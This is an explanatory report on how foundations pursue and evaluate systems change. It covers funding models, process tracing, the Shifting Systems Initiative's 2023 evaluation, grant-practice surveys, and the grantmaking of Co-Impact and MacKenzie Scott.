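| Where to act | Leverage points, often in feedback loops | Places that seem ripe for attention, even if the effects are unclear |
| Grants | Concentrated on the chosen points | Time-limited experiments and long partnerships |
| What the funder writes down first | A theory of change that predicts outcomes | A future worth reaching and loose hypotheses about how to get there |
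| Evaluation | Checks whether the predicted changes are happening | Helps staff learn and adjust as they go |
| Typical tools | System maps, contribution analysis, process tracing | Futures thinking, emergent learning |

Lynn and Coffman argue that the choice between the two models should depend on the system and on how much anyone knows about it, and that some problems call for both. They object to foundations choosing a model because it is familiar, because a trusted consultant offers the tools, or because the whole foundation uses the same reporting forms.

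Prediction is worth the effort when mistakes are expensive and hard to undo. Los Angeles, for example, couldn't test its housing bond by trial and error. Experiments make more sense when they are cheap, show results quickly and do little harm if they fail. The reading foundation could try ten tutoring methods in ten schools and learn a fair amount within a year. Democracy Fund combined the two approaches in its work on Congress. It used a map to help choose the area, then supported many groups within it without knowing which reforms would succeed.

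A foundation that follows what grows can mistake luck for effectiveness. Suppose each of the ten tutoring methods has a 15% chance of being effective. Trying all ten then gives about an 80% chance that at least one works. Suppose also that every effective method produces good results in its first year, and that an ineffective one has a 20% chance of doing so by luck. On average, 1.5 effective methods and 1.7 ineffective ones will look promising, so if the foundation moves its money to the promising methods after one year, more than half of those it funds will be ineffective. Testing them for a second year, in other schools, would raise the share that work from 47% to about 82%.

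Problems also arise when different parts of a foundation follow different models. Lynn and Coffman have seen such mismatches, including one at a foundation in their three case studies where the two models conflicted. At the reading foundation, programme staff might invite schools to experiment while the evaluation office asks each school to predict its third-year test scores. The schools would then choose experiments whose results they already knew. Something similar happened at the California Endowment, which wanted residents to lead but kept sending them frameworks with the outcomes already filled in.

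### Testing a claimed contribution

A funder that predicts outcomes can check whether they happened, but it also needs to know whether its grants helped. To find out through contribution analysis, an evaluator writes out the theory of change link by link, lists other possible explanations for the result, and gathers evidence for and against each. The evaluator then writes an account of what the grant probably contributed and collects more evidence on the weakest part of that account.

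Process tracing is a way to weigh that evidence when there is only one case and nothing to compare it with. For each clue, the evaluator asks how likely it would be if the grant had made the difference, and how likely if it hadn't. Some evaluators put numbers on these likelihoods and apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on a claim before seeing the clue by the ratio of the two likelihoods to get the odds afterwards.

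Suppose the reading foundation has supported a parents' group for four years, and the legislature has just passed a fairer school funding formula. The claim is that the law wouldn't have passed this year without the group.

1. Forty groups lobbied for the law, so the evaluator starts with a probability of 30%. The odds are 3 to 7.
2. A key clause of the law turns out to match a draft that the group circulated a year earlier. The evaluator judges this 60% likely if the claim is true and 15% likely if it is false. That ratio of 4 raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63%.
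3. A neighbouring state with no such group passed a similar law in the same month. The evaluator judges this 30% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false. That halves the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%.

The posterior of 46% is the chance that the group made the difference, not its share of the credit. It depends heavily on the starting point. With the same clues, an evaluator who started at 10% would end at 18%, and one who started at 50% would end at 67%. The likelihoods are judgements too, so the evaluator should write them down before looking at the evidence, and ideally have someone with no stake in the answer do the same.

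Its main benefit is exposing weak evidence. Suppose several legislators publicly thank the parents' group. Politicians thank most groups that supported a popular law, so such thanks might be 90% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false. They would raise the evaluator's confidence in the claim only from 30% to 33%.

The same test applies to the claim that reform groups helped create the House's modernization committee. Nearly every group in the network testified before the committee, but this is weak evidence, because a committee on reforming Congress would invite the known experts no matter who had created it. Emails or draft rules from late 2018 showing that House leaders took up the idea after meeting those groups would be much stronger evidence.

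A foundation that experiments without predicting outcomes needs a different kind of record. Lynn and Coffman suggest a developmental evaluator, who works alongside the staff and reports back as events unfold. This helps the staff adapt, but an evaluator who is part of the team may find it hard to say that nothing is working. To guard against this, the foundation can keep a dated log of what it tried and why, and decide before each experiment what would lead it to stop the experiment, so that it has something to check even without a forecast.

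Few evaluations of either kind seem to help other funders. *Evaluating for the Bigger Picture* (Kelly, Brown and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 survey of more than 120 foundations, 83% of which said their evaluations weren't providing useful information for the field. All four writers had managed or advised on evaluations of community programmes lasting ten years or more. They found that such evaluations tend to answer the programme funder's questions and leave out those that would matter elsewhere. They also found published reports too vague about the decisions and compromises made along the way, and learned more by phoning one another.

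### Accountability for systemic effects

Hanh Cao Yu, who took part in that exchange while at the California Endowment, later returned to the problem at the Center for Evaluation Innovation. The center runs the Evaluation Roundtable, a network of learning and evaluation leaders from more than 150 foundations. *Accountability for Systemic Impact* (Lopez, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written for the network's 2025 meetings, drew on interviews with 65 of these foundations. It found that even those that had adopted the language and strategies of systems change tended to plan, measure and report as if running a self-contained programme, such as delivering meals to old people on low incomes.

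This is close to relabelling. Evaluation and reporting had stayed the same, but the interviews don't show whether the grants had changed. Lopez and colleagues don't say how many of the 65 foundations had each problem.

Lopez and colleagues describe the problems the old habits cause. Foundations set goals for whole populations that are far beyond their influence, which tempts them to claim too much. Boards want evidence in time for the next round of grants, so staff collect short-term wins without asking whether these contribute to longer-term change. Dashboards add up results from places that have little in common. Grantees report to funders on measures the funders chose, and the communities affected have no way to hold anyone to account.

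They instead ask foundations to examine their contribution to a change, without having to prove that they caused all of it. They also want foundations to consider whether their money has done harm. Finally, they suggest starting from a change that has happened and finding out what caused it, instead of assuming that grantees did. This is especially useful because an evaluator who starts from the grant will nearly always find some trace of its influence.

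"Contribution" can be a very weak standard, however. A foundation that paid for one of the forty groups behind a law contributed to it, even if the law would have passed in the same form without that group. Glaisyer and Ruedy, strategists at Democracy Fund, set a stricter standard when they write that impact has to be judged against what would have happened without the intervention. A foundation can meet that standard without claiming all the credit, but it has to be willing to report that a grant made no difference.

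## The Shifting Systems Initiative and what funders changed

Lopez and colleagues found in 2025 that foundations had adopted the language of systems change more readily than new ways of working. Since 2016, the Shifting Systems Initiative has tried to change how foundations work by encouraging them to make longer, less restricted and more collaborative grants. The California Endowment and the Hilton Foundation changed their grants to achieve something else, such as better health or fewer people on the streets, but the initiative's goal was to change the grants themselves, so any success should show up in funders' grant records.

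Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that advises donors, runs the Shifting Systems Initiative. It launched the initiative with the Skoll, Ford and Draper Richards Kaplan foundations and Porticus, according to *Seeing, Facilitating, and Assessing Systems Change* (Grady, Brown and colleagues, 2020). The Chandler Foundation also became a funder.

### What it asked of funders

The initiative's first report, in 2017, summed up its advice in the acronym SCALE: streamline, collaborate, accelerate, learn and empower. Streamlining meant shorter applications, longer funding periods and more unrestricted money. Collaborating meant sharing background checks on applicants, agreeing on common application forms and joining funds run by several donors.

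Granting these two requests could save charities a lot of work. Suppose five foundations support the parents' group from the reading example, and each requires its own application every year. If an application takes 40 hours, the group spends 200 hours a year applying. If the five accept one shared application and commit their money for three years, the group spends about 13 hours a year.

The rest of the advice was for funders to learn which levers matter for a problem, give grantees guidance instead of orders, and offer help beyond money, such as introductions to other donors. This advice is harder to check, and most foundations probably believe they already follow it.

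### Six ways to persuade a foundation

By July 2020 the initiative had held more than 35 events in ten countries. It had no full-time staff of its own, and it did not write down a theory of change until early 2021. In the 2023 *Evaluation of the Shifting Systems Initiative*, Arranz, Beer and colleagues inferred from the initiative's activities that it was using six ways to influence funders.

| Approach | Example | What the evaluators found |
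|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Reports, case studies and a self-diagnosis test for funders | The 2017 report was influential, but there was little sign that anyone used the test |
| Learning by doing | A 2019 workshop on assessing systems change | Some participants changed their strategy or grants |
| Influence from peers | A 2022 series on power and equity, planned for 34 institutions | It supported people who were already interested |
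| Introductions | Meetings between local charities and large American foundations | One organisation got funding after the 2019 workshop |
| Bringing a whole system together | Workshops on health in Kenya and rural inequality in Colombia | Participants liked them but wanted more activists and officials in the room |
| Learning groups | Monthly calls on investments that earn a return | Members valued the open discussion and adjusted their own work |

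The evaluators couldn't rank these approaches, because each aimed at different people and different changes. They concluded that the initiative had tried too many approaches at once, partly because its funders disagreed about how foundations change and its managers wanted to satisfy them all.

### The 2023 evaluation

Between December 2022 and June 2023, the evaluators conducted 37 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten were with the initiative's funders, staff and working groups, ten with organisations it wanted as partners, 14 with people who follow the field closely, and three with people who had attended its workshops. The evaluators also held discussions with 34 participants from Brazil, China, Colombia, India and Kenya, and a roundtable with four critics of philanthropy. In all, they spoke with 84 people.

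By 2021, more than 400 philanthropic institutions had attended the initiative's events, not counting its own backers. But fewer than 10% of the funders' staff who came to one event came to another. This figure counts people, so it would miss a foundation that sent different staff each time, though the evaluators say the events also tended to attract different foundations. They argue that a single event can spark interest, but changing people's deeper assumptions takes repeated contact. If so, most of the people who attended had too little contact with the initiative to change their assumptions.

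The discussions in the five countries produced a mixed picture.

| Country | What had changed | What had not |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Funders and charities worked together more, and the national bank matched some donations | The evaluators report nothing about the length or terms of grants |
| China | Some organisations improved their reporting | There was no significant progress on core funding, and the idea persisted that funders shouldn't cover operating costs |
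| Colombia | More foundations cooperated and planned around whole systems | Many funders, especially international agencies, still gave short grants and judged them against the original targets |
| India | Foundations accepted the concept more widely | Funding practices had not changed significantly |
| Kenya | There were signs of longer and more flexible funding | Core funding was still lacking, and total funding was shrinking |

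These findings rest on about seven participants per country. The pandemic also makes them hard to interpret. It pushed funders in Brazil and Colombia to cooperate, but it turned Indian funders' attention to short-term relief and reduced the money available in China.

### More talk than change

The evaluation's main finding is that there was "substantially more talk about systems change than action". Most people who discussed the subject said so, including foundation staff. One staff member admitted that many funders, including their own foundation, had picked up the lingo without really knowing how to apply it in their daily work.

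Arranz and colleagues describe the harms that follow when a foundation adopts the language of systems change without changing its practices. Applicants have to rewrite their proposals in the new vocabulary and gain nothing from it. If 200 charities each spend ten hours on this, they lose 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The foundation also becomes less accountable, because the new language makes it harder to see that it is still doing the same things. For example, it may respond to a critic who asks why it funds only one-year projects by describing its "transformational strategy".

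The third harm, which the evaluators consider perhaps the most important, is that organisations already working on deeper changes struggle to raise money. The evidence for this harm is weaker, since such organisations might struggle whatever words foundations used. But new language could plausibly make things worse, because a board that believes it already funds systems change has less reason to look for the groups it has overlooked. The evaluators warn that tools and frameworks can act as a "pressure release valve", letting a foundation make small adjustments and feel that it has responded.

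The evaluators say that more training or better frameworks won't close the gap, because it comes from beliefs, power and relationships within philanthropy. They recommend that foundation leaders learn from people outside their usual circle, including grantees who can speak candidly. Some participants objected to systems change itself, which they saw as a technocratic or colonial idea.

### Why there are so many frameworks

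According to the evaluation, consultants write much of the systems-change literature for foundations, and they have a market incentive to present their frameworks as unique or even proprietary.

A foundation has little reason to pay for a framework it could get from any competitor, so consultancies benefit from having a distinctive diagram and vocabulary. Testing a framework against a rival's is less attractive, because the test might show that the two work equally well or that neither makes a difference. Consultancies also have no equivalent of the regulators who make drug companies run trials. The likely result is a growing supply of frameworks with little evidence for choosing between them. The evaluators found roughly this, and describe a field that has trouble agreeing on what works.

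This doesn't mean the frameworks are wrong. Incentives also can't be the whole explanation, because the evaluators found that academics, who have no clients to win, haven't agreed on a theory of systems change either. The subject may be hard to define.

Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors has a similar interest, since it also advises donors. The evaluators suggested tying the initiative more closely to the organisation's advisory work, which could spread the ideas to more donors but would also give the organisation more reason to promote them. They also recommended bringing in an outside strategy facilitator.

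### The case for the initiative

Some participants credited the initiative with real changes. Maria Claudia Santos of the Arturo Sesana Foundation said that the 2019 workshop led to a "180-degree change" there. Staff brought a system map they had drawn by themselves, and realised at the workshop that it left out the views of other people in the system. In 2020 they started again and included those people from the beginning. The account describes a specific change and gives dates, which makes it some of the best evidence in the evaluation. However, the foundation was interested in systems change before the workshop.

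Rob Ricigliano of The Omidyar Group, which published the mapping workbook *Systems Practice*, claimed more broadly that the initiative's reports made it easier for foundations to take up systems work, because staff could point to outsiders who recommended it. Eventually, he said, it became a risk not to try. This is plausible, since a cautious board may trust a well-known adviser and several large foundations more than its own junior staff. But Ricigliano acknowledged that he couldn't link particular changes directly to the initiative. His own organisation can't have got the idea from the 2017 report, since a team that helped develop its method had begun mapping in 2014.

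Both accounts fit the evaluators' finding that the initiative's publications were mainly useful to people already taking this approach. Helping them win arguments with colleagues has value, but it is a smaller achievement than converting sceptics. The initiative had also hoped its case studies would bring money to the organisations they featured, but the evaluators found little evidence that they did. One interviewee said a few people had got in touch after reading a case study, but nothing came of it.

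### How far to trust the evaluation

The initiative commissioned the evaluation and helped design it, and its leaders met the evaluators every week or two. Its leaders and staff could also join the group discussions, where some participants may have been reluctant to criticise a possible source of funding. These conditions would normally make an evaluation too favourable, so the critical findings are more credible than the praise.

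Many of the people interviewed wanted something more radical than the initiative had asked for, and some didn't consider pooled funds or general operating support ambitious enough. By their standard, a foundation could follow all the advice in the 2017 report and still only be talking about change. The evaluation mixes two questions, whether foundations changed the terms of their grants and whether they gave up power, and the answers could differ.

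Only the first question can be answered from the grant records, and the evaluators said they could not systematically assess changes in actual funding. Their main finding is therefore about what well-placed people believed in 2023.

### The initiative since 2023

The initiative followed some of the evaluators' advice and now has an advisory council with members from around the world. Its current web page, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Shifting Systems*, lists four areas of work: climate philanthropy, the use of art and activism to change public narratives, impact investing, and sharing what it learns. An earlier version of the page, *Shifting Systems Initiative*, described the aim as getting funders to provide longer-term and more adaptive money, which none of the four new areas directly addresses.

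It has also kept holding large events, despite the finding about repeat attendance. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Event Writeups* describe a workshop for about 95 people in New York in September 2023, on the theme "So You Think You're a Systems Change Funder", and one for more than 100 in Oxford in April 2025.

The initiative's own funding shows how hard its advice is to follow. The Ford Foundation's public grant record *Core support for the Shifting Systems Initiative* lists $100,000 for the two years to February 2025, and a second Ford record lists another $100,000 for the 18 months from September 2025. The initiative recommends core support, but these grants are short, with a six-month gap between them that other funders may have covered.

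### What the grants show

Surveys of funders can partly make up for the missing count of grants. In *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020) provide a baseline from just before the pandemic. They work at the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys grantees on behalf of foundations. In the previous ten years, 57% of the grants in the Center's data had lasted at least two years and 21% had been general operating support, but only 12.4% had been both. If funders had chosen the two features independently, 12% of grants would have had both. There is therefore no sign that funders were deliberately combining them, which was the initiative's aim.

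The same study found that 63% of foundation chief executives favoured giving more grantees multiyear operating support, but only 17% of those whose foundations already gave some expected to give more in the following year. Buteau and colleagues looked for a common obstacle and didn't find one. Many chief executives whose foundations gave no such grants said they had never considered it, because it wasn't how their foundation worked.

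This partly contradicts the 2023 evaluation, in which interviewees regularly blamed boards. Few chief executives did so in the earlier survey, though they may have been reluctant to criticise the people who employ them. Programme officers were more forthcoming, and 18 of the 30 who had run into barriers said the barrier was people, such as colleagues, donors and trustees.

Practice has changed since then. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *2025 National Study of Philanthropic Practice* (2025) surveyed 765 American grantmakers, and the same organization's *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025) details grant terms. For giving to developing countries, the OECD's *Philanthropy* surveyed 97 funders on how flexible their money was before and after the pandemic.

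| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) share of an American grantmaker's budget that goes to general operating support | 20% (2017) | 38% (2025) |
| American grantmakers that make any multiyear grants | 79% (2017) | 87% (2025) |
| General operating support at the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder | 0.3% of grantmaking (2016) | 21% (2025) |
| Funders in the OECD survey that give mostly flexible money | 24 of 97 (before 2020) | 30 of 97 (after 2022) |

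The rise in operating support is large and followed nearly a decade of little change. It may be somewhat overstated, because foundations reported on themselves and Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Methodology* (2025) acknowledges that political worries probably kept some from responding. Flexible money was also still a small part of development funding. From 2020 to 2023, the OECD counted $6.5 billion in flexible funding and $40 billion tied to particular purposes. Still, "more talk than change" is too harsh a verdict on American funders in 2025, at least on the terms of their grants.

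Foundations seem to have loosened restrictions on their grants more readily than they lengthened them. The 87% includes any funder with even one multiyear grant, and the figure was already 81% in 2008. *From Belief to Practice* (Smith, 2026) cites an Exponent Philanthropy survey in which 80% of foundations made one-year operating grants and only 32% made multiyear ones. In the OECD's data, core support lasted about 2.5 years on average and project funding lasted 3.8 years, though the data on length came from only 34 foundations.

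### What caused the change

This pattern looks like a response to emergencies. A crisis is a good reason to let a charity spend this year's grant as it likes, but it can make a board more nervous about promising money for three years. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation converted many project grants to operating support during the pandemic. The Packard Foundation, which has funded the initiative, says in its *2025 Grantee Perception Report* that it lightened its reporting requirements in 2020 because of the pandemic. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy*, a vice president at Grantmakers for Effective Organizations also credits the pandemic.

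Something similar happened in 2025, when American charities faced political pressure and changes in federal funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Giving* reports on a survey of 227 foundation leaders that August and September. It found that 42% of foundations had made more unrestricted grants than in previous years and 28% had made more multiyear grants.

The initiative may still have helped. A foundation that had heard the case for flexible money in 2018 might have moved faster in March 2020. But other campaigns made the same case, MacKenzie Scott was giving away billions with few conditions, and the foundations that came to the initiative's events were probably already more open to change.

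Two existing sources may provide better evidence. The initiative keeps a directory of who attended its events, and the Center for Effective Philanthropy has grantees' reports on the length and terms of grants from more than 300 funders. Combining them would probably cost less than another conference and could show whether foundations that attended in 2018 or 2019 changed their grants more than similar foundations that did not attend.

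## Longer and freer grants: Co-Impact and MacKenzie Scott

Nearly all guides to systems change recommend large, long and flexible grants, as the Shifting Systems Initiative does in Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Facilitating Equitable Systems Change* (2023). Co-Impact, which pools money from wealthy donors and foundations, has made such grants since it began in 2017 and justifies them with a theory of how systems change. MacKenzie Scott, a novelist whose fortune comes from Amazon shares, gives on even freer terms without tying her gifts to a framework. If Scott can arrive at such terms without a framework, the framework needs some other justification. But the comparison is imperfect because Scott is also one of Co-Impact's core donors.

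### How Co-Impact chooses

Co-Impact's *Handbook* (2021), since updated, describes systems as the norms, policies, laws and institutions that determine what resources and opportunities millions of people get. Co-Impact works on health, education and economic systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and on discrimination against women in all these systems. Under its definition, systems change must bring millions of people a "meaningful and sustained improvement in their lives". This is harder to meet than FSG's definition, which requires only a shift in the conditions behind a problem.

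Co-Impact advises applicants to look for one or a few "key levers" that will influence the rest of the system, rather than try to fix everything at once. Exercise is a similar lever for health, because it helps with diabetes, high blood pressure and poor mental health. The idea is close to Meadows's leverage points, but it doesn't include her ranking or Forrester's models. Applicants find the lever by studying who has formal or informal power over the system and what might motivate those people to change it. They then build a "winning coalition", which nearly always includes government officials.

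Co-Impact focuses on governments because they already employ the teachers and nurses and spend far more than any foundation. It calls it scaling up when a charity takes its tutoring from 50 schools to 500, and systems change when the education ministry adopts the method and has its own teachers use it. The Skoll Centre's *Unpacking Systems Change Philanthropy* (2022) notes that BRAC, a development organisation from Bangladesh, also focuses on governments, while Ashoka backs individual social entrepreneurs. Because Co-Impact relies on governments, it is unlikely to fund work in places with widespread violence or disregard for the law, which are often where people most need help.

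An organisation goes through three stages to get one of Co-Impact's main grants:

1. **Application.** An open call usually lasts two to three months. In 2020 Co-Impact looked for projects that had already helped at least 10,000 people and could reach a million, with evidence that the idea had worked somewhere similar. Start-ups and first pilots didn't qualify. Staff and outside experts review the applications and talk to a shortlist.
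2. **Design.** Each organisation chosen gets up to $500,000 and 8 to 12 months to work out its strategy, which it writes in modules with help from workshops and often a coach.
3. **Main grant.** This lasts five to six years. Co-Impact typically pays 25% to 35% of the project's budget and never more than half, so that the organisation doesn't depend on it too heavily.

The main grants in the first round ranged from $10 million to $50 million, according to Co-Impact (2020). Co-Impact now says that grants from the same fund typically range from $5 million to $20 million.

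The design stage is the most unusual part. It adds about 7% to the cost of a $7 million main grant, or 14% if only half the organisations that finish it go on to a main grant. It is worth the money if it makes the main grants more effective by at least the same percentage. This seems achievable for an organisation with a vague plan, but harder for one that already has a clear one.

### Teaching at the Right Level

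One of Co-Impact's first grants went to Teaching at the Right Level, a method for teaching children who have fallen behind. *Reflections on systems practice* (2022), a chapter on the method's use in Zambia, describes how most curricula stop teaching basic skills by the middle of primary school, so children who haven't learned to read by then get no chance to catch up. Teachers using the method give each child a simple test, then group the class by what children can do, regardless of age or grade. Pratham, an Indian education charity, created the method. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, has worked with Pratham since 2001 to test and spread it.

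Co-Impact began its first round with more than 250 initiatives. In January 2019 it committed $80 million to five of them, as SALDRU's *J-PAL and Indian Education NGO Pratham Awarded Large Philanthropic Grant* (2019) reports. Teaching at the Right Level Africa, which J-PAL and Pratham ran together, was one of four that received between $10 million and $50 million over five years. The programme aimed to reach 3 million children, according to Community Jameel's *J-PAL, Pratham teaching programme in Africa receives inaugural Co-Impact funding*. Co-Impact's grant therefore comes to between $3 and $17 per child, which is only possible because governments pay the teachers.

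But Zambia's government had launched its national version, Catch Up, in 2016, the year before Co-Impact was founded. SALDRU, the South African research unit that hosts J-PAL's Africa office, says the office had already spent four years helping governments and other organisations in Africa adopt the method. In Zambia, at least, Co-Impact joined a reform already under way. Its money may have helped the reform last and spread to other countries.

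Zambia's Catch Up programme reaches more than a million pupils a year. To evaluate it, researchers randomly assigned 182 administrative zones, with 1,115 government schools, either to Catch Up or to ordinary lessons, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Foundational Skills to Improve Learning at Scale in Zambia*. The main result is the title of J-PAL's summary, *National study in Zambia finds a focus on teaching the basics leads to broad learning gains over time*. J-PAL calls the study the first randomised evaluation of the method at national scale.

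The trial isn't fully independent, because J-PAL helped run Teaching at the Right Level Africa, a research partner along with the education ministry. Random assignment limits how much this could have biased the result, and so does the fact that de Barros and Lubozha submitted the study's design for review before they had results to report (*Targeted Instruction at Scale*, 2025).

The trial compares Catch Up with ordinary lessons, so it is strong evidence that Co-Impact backed a good programme. It can't show what the grant added, because Zambia might have run Catch Up without the grant. Measuring that would require comparing how quickly ministries adopted the method in countries where the grant paid for help and in similar countries where it didn't.

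### What Co-Impact's partners say

Every other year, Co-Impact has the Center for Effective Philanthropy collect confidential feedback from its grantees, which it calls partners. For the 2025 *Partner Feedback Report*, 93 of 131 partners answered a survey and 38 gave interviews. The Center describes the exercise as a learning tool, not an evaluation.

Partners spent an average of 100 hours applying, one of the highest figures in the Center's data. Yet their ratings of how helpful the selection process was put Co-Impact in the top 10% of funders, and many said the process had turned a broad idea into a focused plan. They also felt more pressure than usual to change their priorities to win a grant. The six who raised this in interviews didn't seem to mind, but organisations that have just won several million dollars have little reason to complain. One experienced partner said of Co-Impact's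 system for measuring results, "We're just doing it for Co-Impact at this stage."

Partners' ratings of Co-Impact's overall impact on their organisations placed it at only the 31st percentile of funders. This is surprising, because the Center generally finds that funders giving larger, longer and freer grants tend to receive higher ratings. Part of the explanation may be that only 23 of the 93 replies came from organisations with main grants. Still, the rating does not support the idea that Co-Impact's coaching and frameworks add much beyond its money.

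During the design stage, some partners had to build relationships with officials and others without knowing whether Co-Impact would fund the project. In the latest round, Co-Impact was also still raising the money, which caused delays. Gupta, Ablo and colleagues promise in *What we're hearing from program partners and how it's shaping our work* that the design stage will now begin only once Co-Impact has secured the funds.

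Co-Impact's *Learning, measurement, and evaluation* lists the evidence the fund learns from, including partners' reports, these surveys and work with outside researchers. It doesn't list an evaluation of the fund as a whole.

### Scott's gifts

Most of Scott's recipients never applied. Her team researches organisations without telling them, looking for stable finances, a track record, evidence of results, and experienced leaders who represent the community they serve. Many hear nothing until they are told a gift is coming. The gifts are also unusually large. In *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) found a median gift of $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget the year before. Gifts in their survey ranged from $300,000 to $80 million.

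By February 2025 Scott had given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations. She later gave $80 million to Howard University and $70 million to UNCF, which provides scholarships for Black students (Fortune, 2025).

Critics have complained about Scott's secrecy. In 2023 she added an open call, which one researcher told Fortune was clearly a response to questions about transparency and access. The call produced 361 of the 2,325 grants in her public database when the Center drew up its survey. Her team also asks past recipients to recommend other organisations. Co-Impact also relies on connections, and Devex reports that a referral from a current partner is one of the best ways to get its attention. Both funders may therefore miss good organisations that nobody in their networks knows.

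This table compares the two with the typical funder in the Center's data.

| | Co-Impact's main grants | Scott's gifts | Typical funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median size | $7 million | $5 million | $127,000 |
| Length | 5 years on average | No time limit | 2.2 years on average |
| Unrestricted | 52% | All | 25% |
| Work before the grant | About 100 hours across all its grants, plus the design stage | None, outside the open call | Varies |
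| Reporting | About 16 hours a year across all its grants | Little or none | Varies |

The 52% for Co-Impact probably represents 12 of 23 organisations. Nearly half of those with main grants therefore didn't regard their money as unrestricted, even though Co-Impact describes its grants as flexible. Scott has no systems-change framework but has come closer to the terms that the guides recommend.

### What happened to Scott's recipients

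The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed Scott's recipients for three years. In the first year, 277 of more than 700 recipients answered its survey (Fortune, 2022). In the third, 813 of 1,894 did, a response rate of 43%. For the final report, the researchers also compared the tax filings of about 1,000 American recipients with those of charities similar in size, field and sources of income.

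Nearly 90% of leaders said the gift had strengthened their organisation's long-term finances, and 70% said it had significantly strengthened, or would significantly strengthen, the organisation's ability to achieve its mission. Only 7% of leaders expected a lot of difficulty sustaining what the gift had started, and only 2% reported a major problem with it, although other funders had worried that recipients would hire too many people and then run out of money.

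The low number of major problems is fairly convincing despite the response rate. Even if one in ten of the organisations that didn't reply had a major problem, the overall share would be about 7%. The survey could have missed some of the worst cases because the researchers dropped 16 organisations whose leaders they couldn't reach, but that is too few to change the result much.

The evidence that the gifts helped the people these charities serve is much weaker. About a third of the organisations weren't collecting any information on this. The most common measure, used by 44%, was the number of people served, and only 2% were running a randomised trial. One leader reported going from serving 6,000 people a year to 16,000, which shows that the organisation grew but not how much it helped each person. Recipients also have good reasons to speak well of the gifts, including gratitude and the hope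 of another one.

The tax filings, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, show that recipients' spending had grown by nearly 50% two years after the gift, compared with about 25% for similar charities. Recipients also had twice as many months of expenses in reserve, which is unsurprising for organisations that had just received most of a year's budget.

Scott's money doesn't seem to explain all of the growth in spending. Organisations that received gifts in 2021 had spent about 40% of the money by mid-2024. For a gift worth 77% of a year's budget, that comes to roughly 10% of the budget per year, less than half of the extra growth. The gifts may have attracted other donors, since half of the leaders said fundraising had become easier. But Scott also picks organisations with stable finances and good records, which might have grown faster anyway. The researchers matched charities on size,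 field and income sources, but not on how fast they had been growing before. The periods also differed, because the comparison figures always cover 2020 to 2023.

The Center has ties to both funders. Scott gave it $10 million, although other donors paid for the study. Co-Impact pays the Center for feedback, and Co-Impact's chief operating officer sat on the study's advisory group. The report discloses the gift and the advisers' names, but an evaluator with no connection to either funder would be more convincing.

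### Why so few foundations follow

Scott's example hasn't persuaded many other funders. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also surveyed leaders of American foundations that give away at least $5 million a year, and 243 of 777 replied (31%). Only 7% said her approach had some or a lot of influence on their own grants.

The newest figures on general operating support include one-year grants. These are the 38% of budgets that Grantmakers for Effective Organizations found in 2025 and the 25% of grants in the table above. The most direct figure for multiyear operating support is still the Center's from 2020, about one grant in eight.

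In 2020 many foundations had never considered large, multiyear, unrestricted grants, but by late 2024, 52% of leaders thought their foundation should give more of them. About 30% of those leaders said they were already exploring it. About a quarter said their foundation was too small, and a similar share worried that promising future money would put it at financial risk.

The excuse about size is hard to accept. The survey counted any grant of at least six figures as large, and a three-year grant of $300,000 would cost the smallest foundation surveyed $100,000 a year, or 2% of its budget. The worry about risk is more reasonable if a foundation's income varies a lot, but even then the foundation could promise a limited share of its budget in advance.

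Some leaders also doubt that the approach works. In the survey, 62% named the risk of a sudden drop in funding as one of its greatest drawbacks, though few recipients have experienced one so far. When asked how much Scott had increased her recipients' impact, 36% said they didn't know, which was probably the best answer given how little anyone has measured.

### Trust or strategy

These doubts reflect a longer dispute about who should decide how to spend a foundation's money. Supporters of trust-based philanthropy want funders to do their own research, give unrestricted money for several years, cut paperwork and leave the decisions to grantees. Supporters of strategic philanthropy want the funder to choose a goal, work out how to reach it and check whether its grants are helping.

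The argument for trusting grantees is that they usually know more about the work than the funder does and have to live with the funder's mistakes. The California Endowment kept rewriting its framework, and Democracy Fund dropped work on Congress that it was proud of when its strategy changed. An unrestricted gift protects an organisation against these changes in strategy. It also costs less to administer, which leaves more money and time for the work.

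Supporters of strategy can reply that a foundation sees things a single grantee can't, such as two charities duplicating each other's work. A grantee may also sincerely believe in a programme that has no effect. If it gets $5 million and never has to report, the donor and everyone else may never find out. One foundation leader told the Center that without reports, the field misses a chance to learn how this kind of support affects an organisation.

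In practice, the two approaches overlap. Scott trusts organisations only after her team has checked their finances and results, so she is strategic in choosing which ones to fund. Co-Impact endorses trust-based philanthropy in its handbook, but its partners have to write modules, explain their theory of change and learn a measurement system. Scott has also funded both approaches, which suggests she doesn't see them as rivals.

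### What the framework adds

A funder doesn't need a systems-change framework to give longer and freer grants. Scott gave such grants because she was willing to give up control. The framework might still help a funder choose better grantees or make better use of governments.

The case for better choices rests largely on Teaching at the Right Level, which was a good choice. But Pratham and J-PAL had been testing the method in India for years, so any funder looking for strong evidence and large numbers of children could have found it. Co-Impact's rule that a project must have evidence from a similar setting probably mattered more to this choice than its ideas about levers. Scott's team also looks for evidence of results.

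The case about government is stronger. A donor who counts only the people a charity serves may overlook a small team that helps a ministry retrain its teachers, even if that team does far more good. Co-Impact asks who has power and who will pay later, which should help it find such teams and avoid projects that will collapse when the grant ends.

However, some of Scott's recipients work with governments without a funder's framework to guide them. One told the Center that the gift had helped it support government partners as they wrote and launched a national community health strategy. Another had extended its teacher training to every secondary school in an African country, which almost certainly needed the government's consent. These are the recipients' own accounts, and the Center picked them from hundreds of replies, so they don't show how common such work is.

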